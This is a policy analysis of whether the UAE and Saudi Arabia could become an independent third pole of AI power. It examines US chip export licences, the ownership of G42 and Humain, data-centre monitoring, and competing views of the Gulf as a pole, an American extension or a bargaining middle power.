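# Whether the Gulf Becomes a Third Independent Pole of AI Power

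## What a third pole would be, and who the Gulf actors are

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf whose governments have put artificial intelligence (AI) near the centre of their plans for an economy beyond oil. They buy American AI chips, build very large data centres, take stakes in American AI companies and train their own language models. The UAE set up a ministry for AI in 2017. Saudi Arabia started later but has a more ambitious goal. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reports that the kingdom aims to become the world's third-largest AI player after the United States and China. The Gulf states have substantial resources to pursue these plans. Zalayat puts the sovereign wealth of the ruling families of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar at roughly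 $3.5 trillion, and all three countries have spare land and more electricity than they use.

Some people expect this spending to produce a third AI power, independent of the other two. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "independent" means. Defining it requires a few technical terms, which are explained first.

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, which are well suited to the arithmetic inside large AI models. Companies install them in data centres by the tens of thousands, and they use so much electricity that people in the industry describe a site's size in megawatts or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) as often as in chips. A stricter measure, IT power, counts only the electricity that reaches the computing equipment and excludes cooling and losses. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer from the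 Middle East Institute in Washington, contrasts compute with ordinary electricity. Every modern state needs electricity and gains no special advantage from it, whereas training the best models takes the most advanced chips, tightly linked and steadily powered, which few countries or companies can assemble.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time, so it can lose that status when better models appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. The makers of a fully open model also publish its data and training code. Once a government has a copy of an open-weight model, nobody can take it back, but the government still needs chips to run it.

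An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given recipient. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, so the department has a say over data centres abroad.

### Poles, clients and middle powers

A pole is a state or bloc that can build and use advanced AI, and set its own AI policy, without needing another power's permission.

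Hosting a big data centre does not by itself make a country a pole of AI power. If American companies own the servers, run them and choose the customers, the host earns rent and some goodwill but has little AI power. Tables of national capacity may still count the data centre's megawatts as the host's, so they can overstate its power.

A client is a state whose AI capacity depends on a patron that can withhold, monitor or direct it. A middle power is too weak to lead in AI but has assets that give it bargaining room with those that do. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the UAE as something close to a middle power, one of the "swing states" in the technology contest between the United States and China. How hard such a state can bargain depends on its outside option, meaning what it could do if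 its main supplier refused it. The two categories overlap in practice. The UAE, for example, might negotiate very well over where it invests and still need a licence for chips. Both clients and middle powers differ from a pole because another government can veto some part of their AI development.

A strict reading of the definition would leave no poles at all. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips that American firms design, that the United States gets critical minerals from abroad, and that China relies on American semiconductor technology. The two researchers, who work at the consultancy Accenture, conclude that sovereignty in AI is a continuum, and they turn it into an index:

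S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D stands for control of data, C for compute, M for control over models and N for how well the models fit local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, reflect a government's priorities. Capacity rises with spending and then flattens out. For compute, C = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Control over models gets a bonus of θ·D·C, where θ sets its size, so a country short of either data or compute gets almost no bonus. Singh and Sengupta apply the model to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where they see budgets as a looser constraint. They recommend partial openness to foreign technology, with guardrails.

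They are right about the continuum. The index is less useful for the Gulf because it assumes that compute depends only on money and how well a country spends it. The model accounts for a supplier's power to refuse separately, as a penalty that grows in proportion to openness. The index is also a weighted sum, so plentiful data can make up for missing chips. In practice, a state that is refused a licence has only the chips it already owns, which age, no matter how much money or data it has.

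A better test of a pole is whether it can lose a major supplier, suffer for it, and keep going under its own policy, which requires far less than self-sufficiency. Taiwan could in principle stop making chips for American firms, but it depends on the United States for customers and defence, and no Taiwanese office decides who may use a data centre in Texas. China is the more instructive case because Washington has actually refused it the best chips. That reduced quality and raised its costs, but China carried on. Soliman describes a rival Chinese "stack" (the chain of chips, energy, data and models that AI needs) gaining ground through chip volume and aggressive deployment abroad.

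### Six tests

That bar breaks down into six tests.

1. Buying chips, and keeping them, without another state's consent. Chips date quickly, so a state that has to ask again every year or two holds its compute on something like a lease.
2. Deciding who uses the compute. CSIS's researchers note that customers can reach AI chips remotely, so computing power can go astray while the hardware sits safely behind a fence. A supplier worried about that will want a say over the customers as well as the building.
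3. Running the compute at a scale that counts. The comparison is with the sites on which the leading companies train their models, and only chips that are switched on should go into it.
4. Paying for it without giving up control. Outside investors shrink the bill, and may ask for board seats, audit rights or a majority in return.
5. Training models near the frontier. Renting out chips does not meet this test, and neither does adapting somebody else's model. It also takes people: Zalayat warns that Gulf states import much of their expertise, and that imported experts may leave in a crisis.
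6. Protecting it all and acting as one. Data centres are large, fixed targets. "The Gulf" is also at least two governments with separate companies and separate dealings with Washington, and unless they can agree on a policy there are two smaller candidates instead of one large one.

These criteria do not deserve equal weight. Permission to buy chips and freedom to decide how they are used come closest to the definition of a third pole. More compute does not make up for lacking either, because a state with five gigawatts under licence is more dependent than a state with one. Scale, money and models determine whether a state with that freedom would matter to anyone else. A small country running open-weight models on a few thousand old chips might be fully independent but would be too small to count as a pole.

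### The actors and their owners

Abu Dhabi, the capital, directs most of the UAE's AI strategy, and a surprising amount of it depends on Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is the president's brother, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42. Founded in 2018, G42 is the country's national champion, a state-backed company that carries out national AI strategy. It works in AI, cloud computing and data centres.

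G42 is partly American-owned. Its shareholders include Mubadala, a state-owned Abu Dhabi investment fund, and two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity investor Silver Lake. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Egon Durban, who helps run Silver Lake, among the directors. *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, published by the technology news site TNW, relays a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with no final decision. The motive would be access to chips after April 2027. A sale might secure that access, but the country's national champion would then be majority-owned by foreigners, which is hard to reconcile with being a third pole.

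G42's subsidiary Core42 provides cloud services and AI infrastructure. Another G42 unit, Khazna, builds and operates data centres, including the main ones that Microsoft uses for AI in the UAE. The telecoms company e& used to own 40% of Khazna and agreed to sell that stake for $2.2 billion. *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*, in the trade publication MEED, reports that G42 remains the majority owner and that MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes.

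MGX is the investor among these actors, putting money into AI companies and infrastructure at home and abroad. Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon heads it too. It also draws on money from outside the UAE. Its first fund raised $49 billion and drew interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, as Nagraj (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*.

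Two other Abu Dhabi institutions do research. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, trains researchers and recruits faculty from abroad.

Saudi Arabia has put nearly all its AI work into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to run data centres, sell cloud services and build models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM. PIF also merged an older state company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain (PIF, 2025). Zalayat describes Humain as directly subordinate to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the de facto ruler, and sees its template in the state oil company Aramco, a single firm with end-to-end control. Aramco took 49% of Humain in a deal that closed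 in November 2026, leaving PIF with 51%, according to Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Aramco is due to pay the cash during 2026 and is also contributing its own computing and digital assets.

Ownership is therefore much simpler in Riyadh than in Abu Dhabi, because the Saudi state controls both of Humain's shareholders. That may change. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is preparing a stock market listing and seeking billions in new capital.

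Qatar is a smaller actor. It set up its national AI company, Qai, only in late 2025, and Zalayat expects its data centres to reach at most about half a gigawatt by the end of the decade.

### The May 2025 framework and the dates around it

Most of the later argument stems from an agreement reached on 15 May 2025, when President Trump was in Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. Work was beginning on the first gigawatt, and the campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would also lead a consortium investing in AI infrastructure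 elsewhere, including in the United States.

The announcement's terms on who could use the compute matter more than the number of gigawatts. The two governments reserved the compute for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" and promised to work together to verify who the customers are. Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The plan put a great deal of compute in Abu Dhabi, but from the start the Emirati share of it depended on which cloud providers were approved.

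Stargate is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster within the 5-gigawatt campus, though Zalayat and others use the name for the whole campus.

In Saudi Arabia, which Trump visited on the same trip, Humain announced partnerships with Nvidia, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business.

- 2023: the Technology Innovation Institute releases its first Falcon models with open weights.
- May 2025: the United States and the UAE announce their framework, and Saudi Arabia launches Humain.
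- November 2025: Washington clears Nvidia's most advanced chips for both states, tens of thousands for each.
- First half of 2026: the United States goes to war with Iran in Operation Epic Fury, with Emirati support.
- July 2026: a US rule, printed in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), frees approved entities (recipients in the UAE that it names, G42 and Core42 among them) from needing a licence for each shipment of advanced chips.

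## Three views of where the Gulf is heading

Most people who write about the Gulf's AI plans agree that the best chips are American, the money and electricity are local, and the planned data centres are very large. They disagree about what sort of power this will produce. Some expect an independent pole, some expect an overseas extension of American industry, and others expect a pair of middle powers that bargain with both Washington and Beijing. Writers with different expectations all call the Gulf states "AI powers", which makes the pole view look more popular than it is.

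### An independent pole

The best material for this view is in Zalayat's paper of January 2026. Arranged as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Only those who can absorb enormous costs can compete in AI worldwide, and the Gulf's ruling families can.
2. Much of the world is running short of electricity for AI. The Gulf states have power to spare, empty land and governments that can approve a site without long disputes, so they can build faster and bigger than the United States or Europe.
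3. Their rulers can turn a whole state towards one goal. Schools in Saudi Arabia and the UAE already teach AI skills, and the Saudi government intends to train 100,000 specialists by 2030.
4. Over the coming years the two states plan to acquire hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, "volumes possessed only by the United States and China".
5. They store their data in local clouds and develop their own open models, so knowledge builds up at home.
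6. Therefore the Gulf will be able to build and use advanced AI on its own terms.

Zalayat defends the five premises, but the conclusion is stronger than any claim in the paper. Zalayat treats independence as something the Gulf rulers want, and concedes that their AI industries will depend on imported hardware for the foreseeable future.

The argument's weak step is assuming that planned chips will be delivered. On 19 November 2025, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later that day, the US Commerce Department cleared up to 35,000 for Humain, about 6% of that number, and set the same ceiling for G42, as Hancock recounts in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). Washington may well approve more, but the volume in the fourth premise depends on its approval.

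Officials in both countries often use the word sovereignty. Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, the UAE's economy minister, said in 2025 that "AI is a state of sovereignty" and that governments must budget for it as they do for defence. But the Gulf states spend heavily on defence and still rely on American protection, so spending on AI may not make them independent either. *AI sovereignty in the Gulf* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, describes both countries as moving from consuming technology to leading in it.

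Saudi Arabia's aim of third place is more concrete. Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* reports that Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, defines it by AI infrastructure, so the goal is about size. The kingdom could reach it while renting every chip to American companies, and one of Humain's largest projects is a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain also wants to be what Fortune (2025) calls a "full stack" company, one that builds models as well as the data centres that run them. That comes nearer to independence, though Humain's stack does not include making the chips.

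The boldest claim for the Gulf comes from TRG Datacenters, a Texas company that in August 2025 ranked the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third among the world's AI superpowers, ahead of China, as Combs reported in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025). The company credited the UAE with over 188,000 AI chips and about 6,400 megawatts of power capacity, which is far more power than those chips would need. A recent plan by Humain and Nvidia pairs about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, 188,000 chips need less than 600 megawatts. Most of the 6,400 megawatts must have had no chips installed, and probably had not been built, since the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus had been announced only three months earlier. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that either Gulf state is ahead of China.

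Some of the pole view's appeal comes from an analogy with oil. Zalayat explains that Gulf rulers see AI, like oil, as an industry on which all the others depend, so whoever controls its bottleneck has leverage over the world economy. But Aramco could influence prices because Saudi Arabia owned the oil, and the Gulf states do not own the bottleneck in AI, at least while that bottleneck is advanced chips. The analogy would be stronger if electricity became scarcer than chips, and Soliman argued something like this in a May 2025 article, *Energy, Not Chips, Will Determine AI Supremacy*. The Gulf would then share its advantage with China, however, which added more than 210 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025.

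Hardly any serious analyst forecasts real independence for the Gulf, and nobody has put a date or a probability on it. The claim appears mainly in speeches, rankings and headlines. Optimists make milder forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, sees the region as well placed for "a major role" in developing and applying AI. Even the Emirati government's ambitions are narrower than the word "sovereignty" suggests. According to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), the UAE wants to build the infrastructure that powers the most advanced models and chips, not to rival the United States in making them.

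### An extension of the United States

Soliman (2025) also expects the Gulf to come third, and sees this as good for the United States. *From Crude to Compute*, a report published that December, argues that the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) could together form a "third major global node" of compute after the United States and China. American firms would supply the technology, and the node would add to American capacity.

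On this view, American AI companies need more electricity than their own grid can easily provide, while the Gulf states have electricity and capital but lack chips and engineers. China would like to fill the gap but cannot yet. Soliman judges that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is one generation behind the best American designs, and that Chinese companies cannot make and install such chips abroad at gigawatt scale. Beijing may fix that within a few years, but until then Washington has a chance to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem". The Gulf would then gain an industry to follow oil, and American companies would gain capacity and a base for selling AI services to the rest of the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, markets with more than 1.5 billion people.

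Soliman estimates that the six Gulf states could account for 5–10% of new AI chip installations worldwide over the next decade, provided the United States approves the exports. Europe might account for less than 5%. The Gulf would then be a distant third, with at least 90% of new chips going elsewhere. An older estimate that Soliman cites has the United States alone buying about as much cloud computing as all other countries combined.

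The number is also a total for six countries that do not yet operate as one. Soliman wants each state to build its own data centres first and connect them later, sharing electricity and computing capacity across borders. The existing link between their grids, which they use in emergencies, can carry at most 1.2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what the Abu Dhabi campus alone would need.

Soliman's third node would belong to the American-led system, and he doesn't present it as a third pole. He asks Washington to designate the Gulf states as trusted AI allies, avoid overly strict export controls, and speed up reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for security risks. In return, investors on the faster track would accept conditions on who uses the technology, who works on the sites and where the equipment is. He writes that chips,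 data centres and energy "must remain closely aligned with the United States and Europe". His most ambitious suggestion is that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might one day open a factory in the Gulf, but even that would operate within the American-led system.

Soliman has a stake in the subject. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm, supported the report, and he advises clients at the consultancy McLarty Associates. These ties matter more for judging his recommendations than his description of who depends on whom, because his opponents largely agree with that description.

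Calabrese drew a similar picture earlier in 2025 in *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*. In this account, Washington spent years telling Gulf governments to avoid Chinese networks and clouds without offering an affordable alternative, then began to build an American-led system with the Gulf as a core partner. Calabrese describes two camps in Washington. Supporters of diffusion think that selling chips to the Gulf ties buyers to American standards and suppliers. Supporters of denial fear that the technology will leak, or that Gulf companies may one day work against American interests. The second fear suggests that the Gulf is more than a pure client, since a pure client could do little to work against those interests.

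The diffusion camp's fallback argument, made in a Middle East Institute commentary, is that China will step in if the United States turns willing partners away. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, by Alasdair Philips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, took the opposite position in *Foreign Policy* in May 2025. Soliman mainly responds to the idea that Washington should build abroad only with traditional allies such as Canada, Norway, Finland and Australia. He argues that these countries cannot meet the demand by themselves, and that their friendship with Washington will survive a few data centres in the Gulf.

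Sceptics call the same arrangement dependence. An Atlantic Council analysis grants that capital buys the Gulf "negotiating room", but notes that the chips and frontier models it pays for come from just two jurisdictions. ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, thinks only the United States and China come close to having a complete AI industry, which leaves other states to "manage dependencies". Neither contradicts Soliman on the facts. He thinks a reliable American supply is worth the conditions, while the sceptics give more weight to what happens if the supplier changes its mind.

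Events in November 2026 gave both sides new arguments. Jensen Huang, who had promoted national AI projects to Gulf leaders in person, left as Nvidia's chief executive. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would hold because they rest on agreements between governments, though losing Huang "takes something off the table". Winter-Levy, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully how customers use the chips and announce fewer big deals. Members of Congress also renewed their push for three chip-control bills. The change at Nvidia and a defence bill in Washington had both become matters of national strategy for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

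The same week, the UAE and Qatar joined the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led accord on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to strengthen the supply of chips, minerals and energy. It commits its ten signatories to a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and proposes five working groups, so it adds few binding obligations. But joining ties both countries more closely to the American side and makes it harder to describe the UAE as neutral.

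### A middle power that bargains with both sides

On the middle-power view, most of this dependence is real but does not decide where the Gulf is heading. *AI Oases*, a policy paper from July 2025, applies the "swing state" label to Saudi Arabia as well as the UAE, and Calabrese extends it to the whole region. Saudi Arabia used to be the swing producer of oil, able to move the market by raising or cutting output. The Gulf could now become a "swing region" that brokers AI partnerships among the West, Asia and Africa.

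For this to work, the Gulf states must own something that both leaders want, and each leader must worry about the other getting it. The Gulf states must also be able to move at least some of their business from one to the other.

Capital and energy satisfy the first requirement. The second holds for Washington, where officials would much rather have Gulf electricity power American hardware than Chinese hardware. The ability to switch is doubtful and varies greatly from one layer of the technology to the next.

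Some evidence suggests that bargaining works. Washington first approved chips for the UAE in October 2025, after the Emiratis had confirmed matching investments in the United States, according to Soliman. Saudi Arabia may have won better terms. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an essay written after Iran's strikes on the Gulf began in February 2026, compares what the two countries accepted. As a condition of Microsoft's investment, G42 had to give up partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. Riyadh accepted security and reporting requirements for its chips, but Huawei equipment remains in the Saudi 5G mobile network, despite American pressure since 2019. The essay raises the possibility that the Saudi relationship is too big for Washington to impose the same conditions. If so, the conditions attached to American chips are negotiable, as the middle-power view predicts.

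Another view is that the Gulf's investments are payments for access, though the Gulf describes them as leverage. Gulf rulers promised President Trump more than $3 trillion of investment in the United States, and Zalayat reports that they hope this will persuade later administrations to keep supplying chips and military protection. The Gulf has some hold over the United States while the money is only promised, but rather less once it has been spent on American data centres.

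Studies of the UAE tend to take this view. An Atlantic Council case study calls the country an "emerging AI power" and describes its careful balance between the United States and China. A Belfer Center paper describes the UAE as a middle power that uses technology to make up for its small territory and population, and warns that the country's path is "not independent" of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

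#### The European route

Europe offers the Gulf states a way to widen their options without provoking Washington. Jesse Marks made this case in *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington in October 2026. Gulf data centres need customers, and the restrictions that come with American chips limit whom they can serve. European AI companies already work within the American technology system, so they can rent large numbers of chips without raising the same fears as Chinese customers. The European companies also want financing and alternatives to the American cloud companies. Gulf funds could invest in them and then sell them compute.

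The war with Iran strengthens the argument. Iranian attacks on data centres showed the danger of keeping them all at home, and facilities in Europe would earn money out of Iran's reach.

Some of this is already happening. In June 2026 MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral announced plans to expand the Campus AI project to as much as 3 gigawatts across France. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, including about 1 gigawatt of new data centres. Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Humain also announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros, covering infrastructure and models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic.

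Investing in Europe makes commercial sense but does less for the Gulf's independence. Nvidia is part of the French venture, Mistral gets priority access to the venture's compute, and its buildings are subject to French law. A Gulf fund that invests on these terms owns a share of an asset but has little say over AI policy. The European route gives the Gulf more customers and safer locations, but the chips still come from the same supplier. It could still help the Gulf's independence if European governments came to rely on Gulf money enough to object when Washington put pressure on the Gulf, though nobody has tested this yet.

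#### Where the options are

*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* treats hardware, cloud services and models separately. The best hardware needs American approval, and the essay finds no good substitute. A state that uses foreign cloud services can keep its data in a local building, but the company that runs the building remains subject to its own country's laws. Under the CLOUD Act, for example, US authorities can demand records from American operators wherever the servers are.

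Those records include not only stored files but also the queries that users send to a model and the answers it returns, which the essay calls inference data. If a national oil company uses an American-run AI service to plan its trading, its queries reveal production forecasts and hedging strategies. A ministry that asks an AI to work through scenarios discloses which emergencies it is preparing for. Keeping training data inside the country does not protect inference data. No Gulf government has publicly named this exposure as a risk to its sovereignty, although Aramco and Microsoft have agreed to work on "sovereign-ready" infrastructure.

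The Gulf states have the most choice in models. They can use American, European or Chinese ones, adapt an open model, or train their own, as Abu Dhabi has done with Falcon. The essay concludes that spreading purchases across suppliers gives them more options but does not make them independent. It adds that the UAE and Saudi Arabia weaken their bargaining position by competing when they might have bought chips together.

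The option of turning to China gives the Gulf bargaining power, though China has much more to offer in models than in hardware. In September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters that it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, GDN Online reported. The model is based on MiniMax-M3, an open-source Chinese model, according to Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Nobody can take an open model back, although replacing it becomes expensive once public services rely on it. Chinese equipment is tens of percent cheaper than American equipment, by Zalayat's account, and usually comes without conditions on human rights or military use, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent already supply cloud infrastructure in the region. Yet to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest on offer in 2025, both states had to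 keep them physically separate from any Huawei system. Asked about buying from Huawei, Amin answered "I will never do that", in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). If Soliman is right that China cannot yet export chips by the gigawatt, a threat to switch suppliers would not be very credible anyway. The Gulf can reduce Washington's influence somewhat by running Chinese models on American chips, but it cannot yet replace the chips themselves.

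### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement between Soliman and the sceptics is about values, which evidence cannot settle. But the forecasts also differ on several questions of fact.

1. What happens when Washington refuses? Suppose the Commerce Department held back licences for a year. If a Gulf operator kept adding competitive chips on schedule, the pole view would deserve much more credence than it has now. If building stopped until the government gave way, that would favour the extension view. If Washington relented because Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had suspended investments, the middle-power view would have its best evidence so far.

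2. Who chooses the customers? Long leases to American cloud companies, with American vetting of everyone else, fit an extension. A Gulf company that rented a large block of advanced chips to a customer Washington disliked, and kept its supply, would be acting more like a pole.

3. Can China supply hardware at scale? Huawei phone networks and ordinary cloud contracts are weak evidence. The thing to look for is a Chinese AI cluster of several hundred megawatts in the Gulf, with Nvidia chips still arriving next door. That would turn the Gulf's outside option from a talking point into a real one and favour the middle-power view over the extension view.

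4. How much do American companies need Gulf electricity? If they can get enough at home, the Gulf loses its best card and the middle-power view suffers most. If they put work in Abu Dhabi that they have no room for elsewhere, interrupting it would hurt them too, and the host could ask for more.

5. Does the third node get built? Soliman's forecast is 5–10% of new chips over a decade. A share of 1% or 2% would count against his version of the extension view and, more heavily, against the pole view. The middle-power view could survive it, because Gulf money buys some influence even when the data centres are abroad.

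6. Where does the technical work happen? humain-m3 is a Saudi product that a Chinese company made to order. A Gulf laboratory that trained a model from scratch and matched the best American and Chinese models of the same month would support the pole view. More commissions of the humain-m3 kind would point to a well-funded customer with a choice of suppliers.

7. Do the terms follow what each state offers? Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its phone network and G42 had to break with the company. If such differences persist, and the state with more to offer keeps getting the lighter conditions, the Gulf is bargaining. If Washington brings both states under the same rules and neither can get an exception, the extension view fits better.

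## Who controls the chips and the data centres

The US government can control a Gulf data centre by deciding whether chips may be exported to the Gulf, demanding to see what happens to them once they are running, and restricting who uses them. Permission to buy chips matters most over several years, because chips become outdated quickly, but control over who uses them matters more on any given day.

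### Permission to buy

In May 2025, on the eve of President Trump's trip to the Gulf, his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden-era scheme that would have limited chip exports to most countries. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that older rules still required a licence for every sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Approvals came slowly, and American chips did not flow as freely as many people had expected.

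In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared 35,000 Nvidia chips for each national champion, about enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into one that includes South Korea, India and many European states. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war with Iran.

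The change of group makes very little difference for AI chips, though it matters for drones, satellites and much other equipment. This is because BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE and exempted particular recipients by name. Under the Federal Register text, a shipment is exempt from licensing only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | Until when |
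|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| MGX | No, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications | – |
| Other Emirati state-owned companies, and contractors working for government agencies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |
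| Humain and other buyers in Saudi Arabia | No, since the rule covers only the UAE | – |

The American companies got the better terms. Their approval has no end date and lets them import other controlled equipment, such as thermal cameras for guarding a site, while G42 and Core42 may receive only chips and related computing items. A ministry can buy chips for itself, but its approval does not cover its contractors. So if G42's approval lapsed, the government could not buy chips and hand them to G42 to run.

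Unlisted companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, which is fast for export licensing, and must first consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

Lawyers and policy analysts have described the rule very differently. A Just Security article co-written by Winter-Levy describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which could now buy chips by the million. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, says the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". Each is partly right, because G42 can buy almost as much as it likes until April, while an Emirati company that is not on the approved list has about the same access as before. The law firm's reading matters more to whether the Gulf becomes a third pole, because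 Washington has given permission only to listed recipients and can change the list.

### Whether G42 becomes American

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS says in the rule's introduction that if the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It might refer to place of incorporation, headquarters or majority ownership, and Abu Dhabi would have to give up something different in each case.

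Emirati officials seem to have accepted the demanding version. Just Security cites reports of a promise that G42, the UAE's national champion, would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". Within days of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, G42 executives were discussing either selling a majority stake or setting up a new company in the United States, according to TNW, citing Bloomberg. G42 declined to comment on the talks, and no later report confirms a deal. In early December 2026, four months before the deadline, it remains unclear who will own G42 by then.

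Abu Dhabi would give up less control by letting a separate American company hold the chips than by selling a majority of G42. G42, its national champion, could stay Emirati, but it would become a customer of the new company and rent computing time from it.

BIS could also extend the approval, which requires only a notice. This may well be the easiest outcome for both sides, but it would leave G42 facing another deadline.

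Washington increasingly bases its chip export controls on who owns a company, and less on where the chips are going. In November 2026, BIS imposed new licence requirements on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. This helps make American ownership attractive, as TNW argues, but TNW goes too far in claiming that such ownership turns a licence into a property right that needs no renewal. A company with American owners still buys its chips under American export law, and BIS can change its list at any time.

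The July approval also depends on political relationships that may not last. Before the November 2025 approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, and Democrats in Congress asked whether the purchase and the approvals were connected. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, denied this, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. Just Security considers the upgrade vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, partly because the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange for it.

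### Saudi Arabia's separate position

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule. Humain still has to apply for licences, and so do American companies that want to install advanced chips in the kingdom. xAI, for instance, can now receive these chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it still needs one for the 500-megawatt data centre it plans with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

How much this hurts Humain depends on how fast it really wants to build. It received at least some of its Nvidia chips in December 2025. The plan it announced with Nvidia in October 2026 covers about 27,000 more, which could still fit under the ceiling of 35,000 if the earlier deliveries were small. The much larger installations planned from mid-2027 would exceed the ceiling, so Humain will need new approvals at about the time G42 learns how useful its own status is.

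Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states. Under the same rule, Saudi ministries could buy chips freely, but state-owned companies such as Humain could not unless BIS named them. If BIS attached the same condition as it did for G42, the Saudis would face a harder choice than the Emiratis, because G42 already has American shareholders and Humain would have to find its first.

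### Monitoring

Customers can rent chips from abroad, so American officials have asked to see inside Gulf data centres. G42 has responded with a compliance system for controlled technology, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the frameworks that Emirati companies built for earlier licences cover physical security, cybersecurity and the diversion of chips to forbidden users. The firm expects Washington to measure other companies in the region against these frameworks.

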